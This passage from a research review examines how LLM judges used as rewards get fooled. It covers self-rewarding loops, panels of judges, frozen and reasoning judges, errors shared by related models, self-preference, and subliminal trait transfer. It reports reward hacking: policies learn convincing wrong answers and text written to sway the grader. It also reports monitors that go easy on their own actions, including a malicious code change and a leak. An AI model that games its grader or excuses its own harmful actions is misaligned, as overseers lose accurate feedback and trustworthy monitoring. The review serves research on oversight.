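The judge–truth gap follows from Collot and colleagues' equation for the pass rate. Subtracting the policy's accuracy, q, and writing the false-negative rate for the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, gives

gap = (1 − q) × false-positive rate − q × false-negative rate.

The gap is largest when the judge accepts everything, in which case it equals 1 − q. It can therefore reach 80 points for a policy that is right 20% of the time, but only 10 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

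| Accuracy | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Gap, in points | Largest possible gap | Wrong answers among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 5% | 14.5 | 30 | 21% |
| 20% | 60% | 5% | 47 | 80 | 72% |
| 90% | 60% | 5% | 1.5 | 10 | 7% |

All three rows describe the worse judge from the earlier example, whose discrimination is 0.35 in every row. Its gap is 47 points for the policy with 20% accuracy but 1.5 points for the one with 90%. A small gap may therefore come from a good policy rather than a good judge.

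Zhou uses the bound to predict which policies are at risk and calls it falsifiable. But the bound follows from simple arithmetic when it uses the policy's current accuracy, so no experiment could contradict it. Zhou's practical version uses the accuracy before training, which assumes that training doesn't make the policy less accurate. Experiments can show whether that assumption holds and how close the gap comes to its limit.

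### An audit with a hidden answer key

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3 4B and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and judged them without an answer key. When it accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, the two formed a training pair for direct preference optimisation, the algorithm from the self-rewarding loop. Zhou then checked the model's final answers to 1,319 test questions against an answer key that never appeared in a prompt or affected a reward.

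Zhou switched off the policy's reasoning mode and required a fixed answer format to keep its accuracy low. This left many mistakes for the judge to catch or miss.

Over three training runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to an average of 94%, while the policy's accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy ended at 73.5 points, close to the limit of about 80. Most of that gap, 51 points, existed before training because the untrained model already accepted about 65% of wrong answers. Training added the other 23 points. In three further rounds, measured on a smaller audit of 128 questions, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

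Since one model was both policy and judge, the rise could have come from a change in the judge. To rule this out, Zhou froze the original judge and had it grade the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. On the smaller audit, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%. In the same test, the rate rose from 44% to 93% with an 8B model and from 60% to 89% with a 14B model. The number of wrong answers hardly changed, so the policy had not become less accurate, but its mistakes had become more convincing to the unchanged judge.

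Zhou ran another control to test whether the training algorithm itself caused the inflation. It used the same data and algorithm but based the reward on the true answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap moved by less than 1. In the matching runs with the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from training on the judge's verdicts.

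Zhou's explanation is that a judge without an answer key grades how plausible an answer looks. The same model solved 93% of these problems when it didn't see the policy's answer, so the judge didn't lack the mathematical ability. The wrong answers it accepted after the policy was trained were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those it accepted before, so the policy wasn't relying on odd formatting or length. When a prompt told the judge to solve the problem itself and reject when unsure, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Making it commit to its own answer first worked far better.

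This judge had at most 256 tokens to grade an answer, so the result may not apply to judges with more room to reason.

### Would other judges have caught the errors?

If the policy had only learned the quirks of its own judge, a different judge should still catch its mistakes. Zhou had several other models grade the same answers. The table shows the training run with the mildest inflation.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | Discrimination, before and after training |
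|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, same model as the policy | 65%, 91% | 0.31, 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59%, 83% | 0.36, 0.10 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57%, 77% | 0.38, 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48%, 57% | 0.27, 0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76%, 92% | 0.21, 0.05 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44%, 55% | 0.31, 0.09 |

Every judge, including two from other developers that had played no part in training, became much worse at telling the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones. The false-positive rate rose by 20 to 26 points for the Qwen judges, 15 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. A shared origin might explain the larger rises among the Qwen models, but Gemma already accepted 76% of wrong answers at the start, so its rate had less room to rise. Llama's discrimination fell partly because it also accepted fewer correct answers, down from 75% before training to 65% afterwards.

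Requiring all three families to agree helped little. In the run shown, the panel accepted 55% of wrong answers after training, barely fewer than Llama alone. On average across three runs, it accepted 65%, up from 44%, and its discrimination fell from 0.32 to 0.08.

Using the panel's verdict as the reward made the problem worse. On the smaller audit, the panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73% over three runs, with no gain in accuracy. The share of wrong answers accepted by Qwen3 14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. Training against a single judge from another family also failed. A Qwen policy with a Llama judge ended with a 40-point gap.

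Zhou gives a mathematical reason why panels fail. Suppose each of three judges is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and their errors are otherwise independent. If each accepts a moderately plausible wrong answer half the time, all three accept it only 12.5% of the time. If training produces wrong answers that each judge accepts 95% of the time, all three accept 86% of them. More plausible wrong answers also get through more often under any other voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can't turn an acceptance into a rejection. The argument depends on the judges responding to the same kind of plausibility. A panel would do better if one member checked answers differently, for example by running code.

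### Where inflation was small or absent

The 73.5-point gap comes from a policy that wasn't allowed to reason normally. In a single run where Zhou let Qwen3 4B reason step by step, its starting accuracy on a variant of the same dataset was 84%, and the gap after training was 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers, so the gap was small mainly because the policy made few mistakes. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the policy was truthful 89% of the time and the judge showed no inflation.

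Policies that reason normally can still have low accuracy if the task is hard enough. In the programming experiment, Qwen3 1.7B reasoned freely and solved about 30% of the problems. Its judge accepted 45% of the wrong programs before any selection or training. Zhou tested only selection on this task, so it remains unclear how much training would have inflated the judge's verdicts.

The effect also varied between runs. Zhou repeated the full loop five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, again on mathematics problems and with low accuracy. In three runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, and the false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. The other two runs showed no inflation. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any of the five.

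A frozen Qwen3 4B judge regraded the answers from three of the Gemma runs. Its false-positive rate rose from 35% to 62% and 64% in two runs with inflation, and fell to 31% in one without. So whatever caused the difference between runs was visible in the answers. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, inflation was weaker, which is consistent with this judge accepting only 13% of wrong answers at the start.

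### Does the judge need to be ahead of the policy?

Developers may have to use an older, weaker model to judge a newer one. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied this situation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style mathematics problems, with a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon rose above it.

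The policy's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then declined, while its reward kept rising. Over the same period, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers steadily fell. The policy learned to include text aimed at influencing the judge. The judge's weights never changed, but its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Unlike Zhou's policy, this one could reason at length and improved before it declined, so inflation isn't limited to small models with reasoning turned off. Adding a second player that argued against each answer kept the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true answers stable for much longer.

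When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to 50 words, the policy exploited it faster. They suggest that the problem gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. But weakening the judge both widens the capability gap between judge and policy and makes the judge worse in absolute terms.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by pairing different judges with different policies. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out GSM8K problems before reinforcement learning. The frozen judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge saw a problem and a solution, and the reward was its relative preference for "Yes" over "No" as the next word.

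Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, then kept the threshold fixed. The measure of failure is the share of initially rejected wrong answers that the judge has in effect lost the ability to reject:

depth = (later false-positive rate − initial false-positive rate) / (1 − initial false-positive rate).

A depth of 0 means no change, and 1 means the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table shows averages over two to four runs per pairing, and the later figures come from steps 101 to 150.

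| Judge | Policy | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before and later | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16%, 47% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22%, 54% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27%, 86% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28%, 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27%, 89% | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36%, 78% | 0.65 |
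| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45%, 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43%, 99% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45%, 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55%, 99% | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54%, 91% | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56%, 98% | 0.97 |

All the judges got worse at rejecting the policy's mistakes, but those with a higher AUC before training generally lost less. The rank correlation between AUC and the depth of the loss was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Wang notes that the interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the 12 pairings were independent, when many share a judge or a policy.

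None of the pairings detectably improved accuracy on the held-out problems, and accuracy fell under the weaker judges. With OLMo-2 1B as the judge, the 0.5B policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge's acceptance of its answers rose from 62% to almost 100%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy reached about 98 points, well above Zhou's limit of 67, which is based on starting accuracy.

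As a control, Wang trained both policies with the true answers as the reward. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge's reward explains that policy's earlier lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error, so it might not have improved in so short a run even with a perfect judge.

Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted contained ordinary mistakes, such as a missing step or a wrong operation. One was correct until the last step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. These errors transferred less well to other judges than Zhou's did. Llama 3.2 3B rarely accepted the wrong answers that the smallest Qwen2.5 judge had accepted, and it accepted only some of those that the larger Qwen judges had.

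It is unclear whether the capability gap matters. Wang defines the gap by comparing the judge's AUC with the policy's accuracy. By this measure, the 3B Qwen judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was ahead of the 1.5B policy. Yet the 3B judge reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner, which we wouldn't expect if the gap determined the outcome. Across all 12 pairings, however, Wang couldn't statistically separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own skill.

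Only one judge in Wang's study was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. The study therefore provides little evidence about the situation that Kenton and colleagues studied, in which the policy overtakes the judge.

Gao and colleagues came closer to isolating the gap by keeping the reward model fixed and changing the policy's size. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same difference between proxy and gold scores. This suggests that the policy's size doesn't have a large effect. But they compared only two sizes, and reward models that output a number may behave differently from language-model judges.

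It's equally hard to tell whether a shared family made Wang's judges easier to fool. Among the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the Qwen judge resisted the 0.5B Qwen policy best, with a depth of 0.37 compared with 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. But it also had the highest AUC, so its advantage may reflect greater skill. The 3B Qwen judge is closer in skill to the other two. Its AUC of 0.844 is near the 0.842 of Llama 8B and the 0.829 of OLMo-2 7B, and its depth of 0.82 falls between theirs. These three judges differ in size as well as family, but their results show no clear advantage or disadvantage to sharing the policy's family.

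The study covers one task, one prompt and judges that answered without reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

### Judges that reason before grading

Zhou's and Wang's judges could do little reasoning before scoring, so a natural remedy is to let the judge reason first. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested this on general instructions without answer keys, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a large language model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, some directly and others after writing out their reasoning. Frozen copies of these smaller judges then supplied the rewards for training three policies with 4 to 8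 billion parameters.

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top score from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, even at 14 billion parameters.

With reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, and rose faster after roughly 700 to 1,000 steps. But when Liu and colleagues read the answers of the most successful policy, they found that it was no longer doing the tasks. In all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, it produced text designed to influence the grader, and the gold judge rewarded it. Several attempts to warn the gold judge in its instructions failed. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 served as the judge, ranking above several much stronger models.

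The gold judge in this study is a language model, so its score can't show that an answer is good. The experiment measures whether the trained judge and the gold judge agree, and they can agree because the same text misleads both. Liu and colleagues trained the successful reasoning judges on the gold judge's written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained only on its scores led to the same fall in gold scores as non-reasoning judges. Learning to imitate the gold judge's reasoning may also have passed on its weaknesses, making shared errors more likely. The study doesn't test this, though, and similar text also misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't trained on the gold judge's reasoning.

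Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers before training did not reveal which would fail. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a 14B non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and a 4B reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the gold judge's scores fell for policies trained with the 14B judge and rose for those trained with the 4B judge. Wang's finding that higher AUC was associated with greater resistance may therefore not apply to judges that reason before answering.

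### Frozen judges that held up

Some frozen judges have stayed accurate while a policy trained against them. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge adjusted so that its stated probabilities match how often answers are correct. The adjustment used answers from four other models, and the judge then rewarded Qwen3 1.7B for 100 steps. The judge's average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run. This is good evidence against reward inflation, although an average can stay close to the truth while the judge gets worse at telling individual answers apart. The run was also short, and in 57% of the groups of eight answers, the answers were all right or all wrong, which left the policy little signal to exploit.

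*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) measured how well a frozen critic, a model that estimates whether an answer will turn out to be correct, ranked the policy's answers while providing its reward for 310 steps. The critic's AUC on those answers changed by no more than 0.006 per 100 steps in any of the runs that trained normally. But the outcome of training depended on how the developers turned the critic's scores into rewards. When they used the raw, uncalibrated scores, the policy's answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. When they rewarded small differences in score, the policy improved at first, then got worse as it exploited the critic's remaining preference about length.

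*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used a discriminator, a model trained to score expert answers above the policy's. After a policy had trained against a frozen discriminator, the discriminator almost always scored the policy's answers above the experts' (AUC below 0.1), and average answer length had grown from 574 to 1,480 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the policy, average length grew only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the resulting policy won 84% of direct comparisons with the one trained against the frozen discriminator. The AUC here measures how well the discriminator tells expert answers from the policy's, not how well it detects factual errors.

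How far the damage spreads also depends on the kind of error. For *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training runs in which models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered factual questions or said "I don't know". On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own policy's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was only 3 points, so the policies had mostly memorised individual wrong answers that their judge accepted. But the policies did carry over the form of their answers, giving longer answers to new questions in all eight runs with a grader that rewarded length. This may be why inflation reached unseen problems in the mathematics experiments, since a convincing way of writing out a solution, unlike a wrong fact, works for many problems.

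A frozen judge can also do lasting harm by rejecting correct answers. One strict judge in Yue and Vance's study rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states. After training, Llama 3.1 8B said "I don't know" to 98% of the questions about such capitals that it had previously answered correctly. None of these questions had appeared in training. When Yue and Vance blocked that reply, the model gave the right capital 94% of the time. It still knew the answers, but it had generalized from a few rejections to avoiding the whole category.

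## Do a judge and a model with a common origin miss the same errors?

Suppose a judge and a policy each answer 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, and the judge accepts exactly the answers it would have given. Suppose also that whenever both miss a question, they pick the same wrong option. If they miss questions independently of each other, they both miss about 4, so the judge accepts those 4 errors and catches the policy's other 16. If they both miss 15, the judge catches only 5.

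| | 4 shared errors | 15 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Correct answers accepted, of 80 | 64 | 75 |
| Pass rate | 68% | 90% |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.19 |

The judge knows equally much in both cases. What differs is whether it knows the things that the policy doesn't.

Models share far more errors than chance would produce. Those from the same developer or with the same architecture share the most, but unrelated models also share many. The overlap grows as models get more capable. Judges favour their own answers and those of related models, though recent studies that control for the quality of the answers find a much smaller effect than early studies suggested.

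### Measuring overlap in errors

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so plain agreement says little about shared errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that corrects for this, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

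Observed agreement is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each chooses at random according to its own stated probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has m options, then

chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1).

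The formula divides by m − 1 because two independent models that are both wrong will often choose different wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

If the questions in the example have four options and both models are certain of every answer, chance agreement is 0.653. With 15 shared errors, the models agree on 90 questions and CAPA is 0.71. With 4 shared errors, CAPA is 0.08. This is slightly above zero because the example assumes the models choose the same wrong option on all four questions, while independent models would match on only a third of the questions they both get wrong, on average.

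Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can understate how alike two unsure models are. For example, two identical copies of a model that assigns the correct answer a probability of 60% on every two-option question have a CAPA of 0.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once with answer options and once without. They calculated CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges then marked the free-text answers as correct or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen2.5 7B.

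All nine judges accepted more answers from models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity, measured by CAPA, and the share of answers accepted averaged 0.84. Part of this reflects accuracy, since capable judges resemble other capable models, whose answers are more often correct. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. They note that this doesn't establish causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good method for doing that.

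Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar errors. More capable models tend to be more confident, which alone could raise CAPA, their measure of similarity, but they report the same trend with other measures. If this trend continues, choosing a judge from another developer will give less protection against shared errors as models improve.

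### Shared errors between unrelated models

A simpler measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated this for 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. On the larger leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On the smaller one, the figures were 60% and 33%.

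Some of this agreement may come from wrong options that are easy to mistake for the right one, or from errors in the answer keys. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to the pairs to estimate how much comes from common origin. On the larger leaderboard, a pair of average accuracy that shared neither developer nor architecture agreed on about 40% of joint errors. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6, so a pair with both would agree on about 54%. Roughly two thirds of that pair's agreement above chance would remain without the shared developer and architecture.

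On the smaller leaderboard, where information about architecture was often missing, a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added more than twice as much. In a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well applicants fit a job, a shared developer made no statistically significant difference.

These categories depend on what developers disclose. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Agreement that close is hard to explain without a common origin, so a judge that appears independent may share an origin with the model it grades.

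Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for grading the others, as in the opening example. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, often by the most for models from its own developer. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had answered incorrectly.

Most judges can do more than compare an answer with their own, so a judge may still catch an error it would have made itself. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly. They had 37 models reason about each answer before accepting or rejecting it, using nine sets of tasks with known answers. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own families, and slightly fewer from other families.

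To measure the effect of shared errors, Lu and colleagues calculate a "verifier gain", which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the policy's accuracy. In the opening example, the judge with 4 shared errors accepts 68 answers, of which 64 are correct, for a gain of 14 points. With 15 shared errors, the gain is only 3 points. In their experiments, the strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging themselves, more from judging related models, and most from judging models from other families.

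One likely reason is that these models check their work before they answer. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a policy has already removed the errors it can recognise, most of those left are ones it can't, so the same model won't find many of them on a second look. A different model of equal overall skill may still catch some. Common origin could therefore matter more for policies that reason at length than for simple ones.

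Lu and colleagues also found that, across pairs of models, judges accepted more wrong answers when the policy's solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families. This is again a correlation, and when they compared families, they didn't match the judges by skill or the wrong answers by difficulty.

### Do models prefer their own answers?

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers that it wrote. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that language models favoured their own news summaries, and that this preference correlated with their ability to recognise their own writing. This is worrying for AI oversight because it suggests that a judge might be lenient towards itself or its copies.

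The obvious objection is that a good model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Later studies dealt with this by using tasks with known answers, or other judges as a standard of quality, and counting only the cases where the judge voted for its own worse answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the resulting bias as

bias = (1 − w) × unearned votes − w × withheld votes,

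where w is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Unearned votes are how often the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and withheld votes are how often it picks the other answer when its own is better. This has the same form as the judge–truth gap, with unearned votes in place of false positives.

But Roytburg and colleagues point out that a judge's votes for its own wrong or worse answers don't prove favouritism either. If the judge got a question wrong, the question was probably hard for it, and it may be guessing when it compares the answers. They therefore replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also failed, and asked the judge to vote again. They count as self-preference only the votes that the judge's own answer received beyond those the replacement received.

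They applied this test to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared. The table shows some of the results.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics (MATH-500) | 32.9% | −4.7 |
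| Qwen2.5 3B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 60.0% | +12.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | +19.3 |

On the summaries from the original study, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own worse answers than for other models' worse answers. But on MMLU, the excess grew steadily as the Qwen2.5 judge got larger. The 72B model got only 50 of these questions wrong, so its figure is imprecise, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Asking judges to reason first did not reliably reduce the bias and seemed to increase it for some Qwen models.

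Both columns matter to someone who relies on the judge. A judge that backs its own wrong answer half the time oversees itself poorly, whatever the reason. The excess measures only how much of the problem would go away if another model had written an equally bad answer. That other model may share the judge's blind spots, so a small excess doesn't mean that few errors are shared.

The choice of measure also affects the result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer higher than the other judges did, by between 0.3 and 2.9 places. But one judge, Terra, scored its own answer 0.75 points out of five lower than the others did, while still ranking it above 94% of its competitors. A strict judge can score its own answer low and still rank it highly because it scores the other answers even lower. Raw scores were equally hard to interpret in *Self- and Other-Labels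 Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Some of its ten judges rated their own work higher than other models' work and some rated it lower, and the apparent self-preference disappeared after controls.

### Judges from the same family

Developers who stop a model from grading itself may still use a judge from the same family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, studied this with models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 families. Judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, with the answers shown in both orders, producing 9,312 verdicts. No judge graded its own answers.

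Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favor their own model family by having four judges vote on the same answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% of the votes from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. Yi's answers received 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Each of these two judges therefore gave its own family about 7.6 percentage points more than the other judges did. If the study had looked only at how often each judge preferred its own family, Qwen would seem heavily biased and Yi unbiased, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the weakest.

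All four families had a positive bias, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, with an average of 6.7. Adjusting for human preferences on a subset of the answers didn't reduce the bias. Familiarity may partly explain it. Judges assigned about twice as high a probability per token to text from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%.

However, differences in the judges' skill can look like family bias. A judge that chose at random would give every family 50%. Compared with better judges, it would seem to favour weak answers, so Yi's result could come from a Yi judge that hardly distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Random choice can't explain Gemma's result, because the Gemma judge gave Gemma 54.3% while the others gave it 45.9%. Awuni and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. This happened with 55% of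 verdicts and may have hidden some real preferences.

Training data alone can also create a bias, as in Li and colleagues' experiments on preference leakage. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three other language models as its standard of quality, found that a judge's post-training data and response style can affect how much it favours its own answers.

These studies, like Li and colleagues' experiments, measure favouritism, so we can't use a seven-point bias in choosing between two answers to estimate how many more errors the judge will miss.

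### Rating one's own actions

Coding assistants often write a change to a program and then assess it in the same conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether this makes them more lenient. They showed ten models the same action in different ways. In the baseline, the user presented the action for review at the start of a new conversation. In the other conditions, the action appeared as something the model had just done, either earlier in the same response or in its previous turn.

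The judge and the action stay the same, so neither the judge's skill nor the quality of the work can explain a difference in ratings. The models rated the risk as lower and the code as more correct when the action appeared to be their own. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and at 0 when the leak appeared as its own earlier action.

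The bias also made the ratings less informative. When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, its ratings separated changes that passed the tests from those that failed with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the code appeared in the previous turn, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the code in one response. Ratings rose more for incorrect code than for correct code, so a stricter cut-off can't fully correct the bias.

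Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference if the code still came from the user. The conversation's structure mattered more, especially when the model had in fact written the code. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in a format that implied it was Claude's own, its AUC stayed at 0.99. A developer who tests a monitor on another model's work could therefore miss the problem. More reasoning didn't consistently help.

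Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and they don't know how large the effect would be in long assignments. Giving the judge the action in a new conversation is an easy partial remedy, and most training loops already do this. The AUC of 0.99 also shows that a model with the same weights as the policy can judge it very well on some tasks, so a judge and a model with a common origin don't always miss the same errors.

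### Can a judge pass on its own traits?

A judge might also make a policy more like itself during training. This possibility comes from research on subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from seemingly unrelated data. In the original experiments (Cloud et al., 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred a particular animal wrote sequences of numbers. A "student" trained on those numbers came to prefer the same animal, even after the numbers were filtered. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same or a similar model.

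The policy doesn't learn to imitate anything a judge writes, so a judge has a much narrower channel for passing on traits. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether preferences between answers are enough to pass on a trait. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second copy, told for example that it loved cats, acted as the judge. The software compared each list's probability under this instruction with its probability under a neutral one, then marked the list with the largest increase as preferred and the one with the smallest as rejected. Training on these pairs made the student model favour cats more, and reversing the labels made it favour them less. The effect was weaker for pandas.

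Magistrali and colleagues subtracted the neutral judge's scores, which removed everything except the trait. An ordinary judge's scores reflect much more than the trait, so Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the full score as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Their students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the same base model as the student, with a preference for one animal added by a prompt or by fine-tuning. Kim and Choi compared each student with another that had the same starting point but was trained by a judge that preferred a different animal.

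They explain the first training step with an approximation. If B is the student's preference for one animal over the other, the change in B is roughly

ΔB ≈ η Σ A(c) k(c).

The sum covers all the lists c that the student wrote in that step, and η is the learning rate. A(c) is how many standard deviations the judge's score for a list is above or below its group's average. k(c) is how much more likely the list becomes when the student's weights move in the direction that increases its preference for the animal. The same weights produce the lists and the student's answers about animals, so making some lists more likely also makes "elephant" slightly more likely, even though the lists contain only numbers. The trait passes to the student if the judge tends to give those lists high scores.

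Kim and Choi detected this effect in 17 of 46 usable set-ups. The effect disappeared in both set-ups where they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. The changes were small. One example they give is a 7% difference in the relative probability of the two animals' names. The animals that students named changed in only two set-ups.

Common origin mattered here. The scores of judges based on other models also showed the preference, but on different lists. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any set-up with a judge from the other family, or in 16 tests with 8B judges, some of which were from the student's own family. This suggests that being from the same family isn't enough. But effects are hard to detect at this size, so transfer between different models may still occur.

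Further runs of the experiment used judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. Some students moved towards the judge's preference, by up to one percentage point in the choices implied by their probabilities. In two of the six set-ups with a clear effect at the end of training, the students moved away from it.

So subliminal learning does occur with judges, at least in small models whose judges score text by how probable it is. Judges that read an answer and write a verdict are more common in practice, but Magistrali and colleagues made only preliminary attempts with them. These experiments also measure preferences, not missed errors. If a judge can pass on a tolerance for some kind of error in the same way, training could create a blind spot that the judge and model didn't share at the start, but none of these studies tested that.

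### Comparing judges of equal skill

An experiment that separates the effect of common origin from ordinary weakness has to vary the relationship between judge and policy while keeping the judge's skill constant. The existing experiments each do part of this. Roytburg and colleagues changed who wrote the answer while keeping the judge and the question fixed, but they measured votes between two answers. Awuni and colleagues had different judges grade the same answers, but the judges differed in skill. Wang comes closer with three judges that had similar initial AUCs, but they differed in size as well as family.

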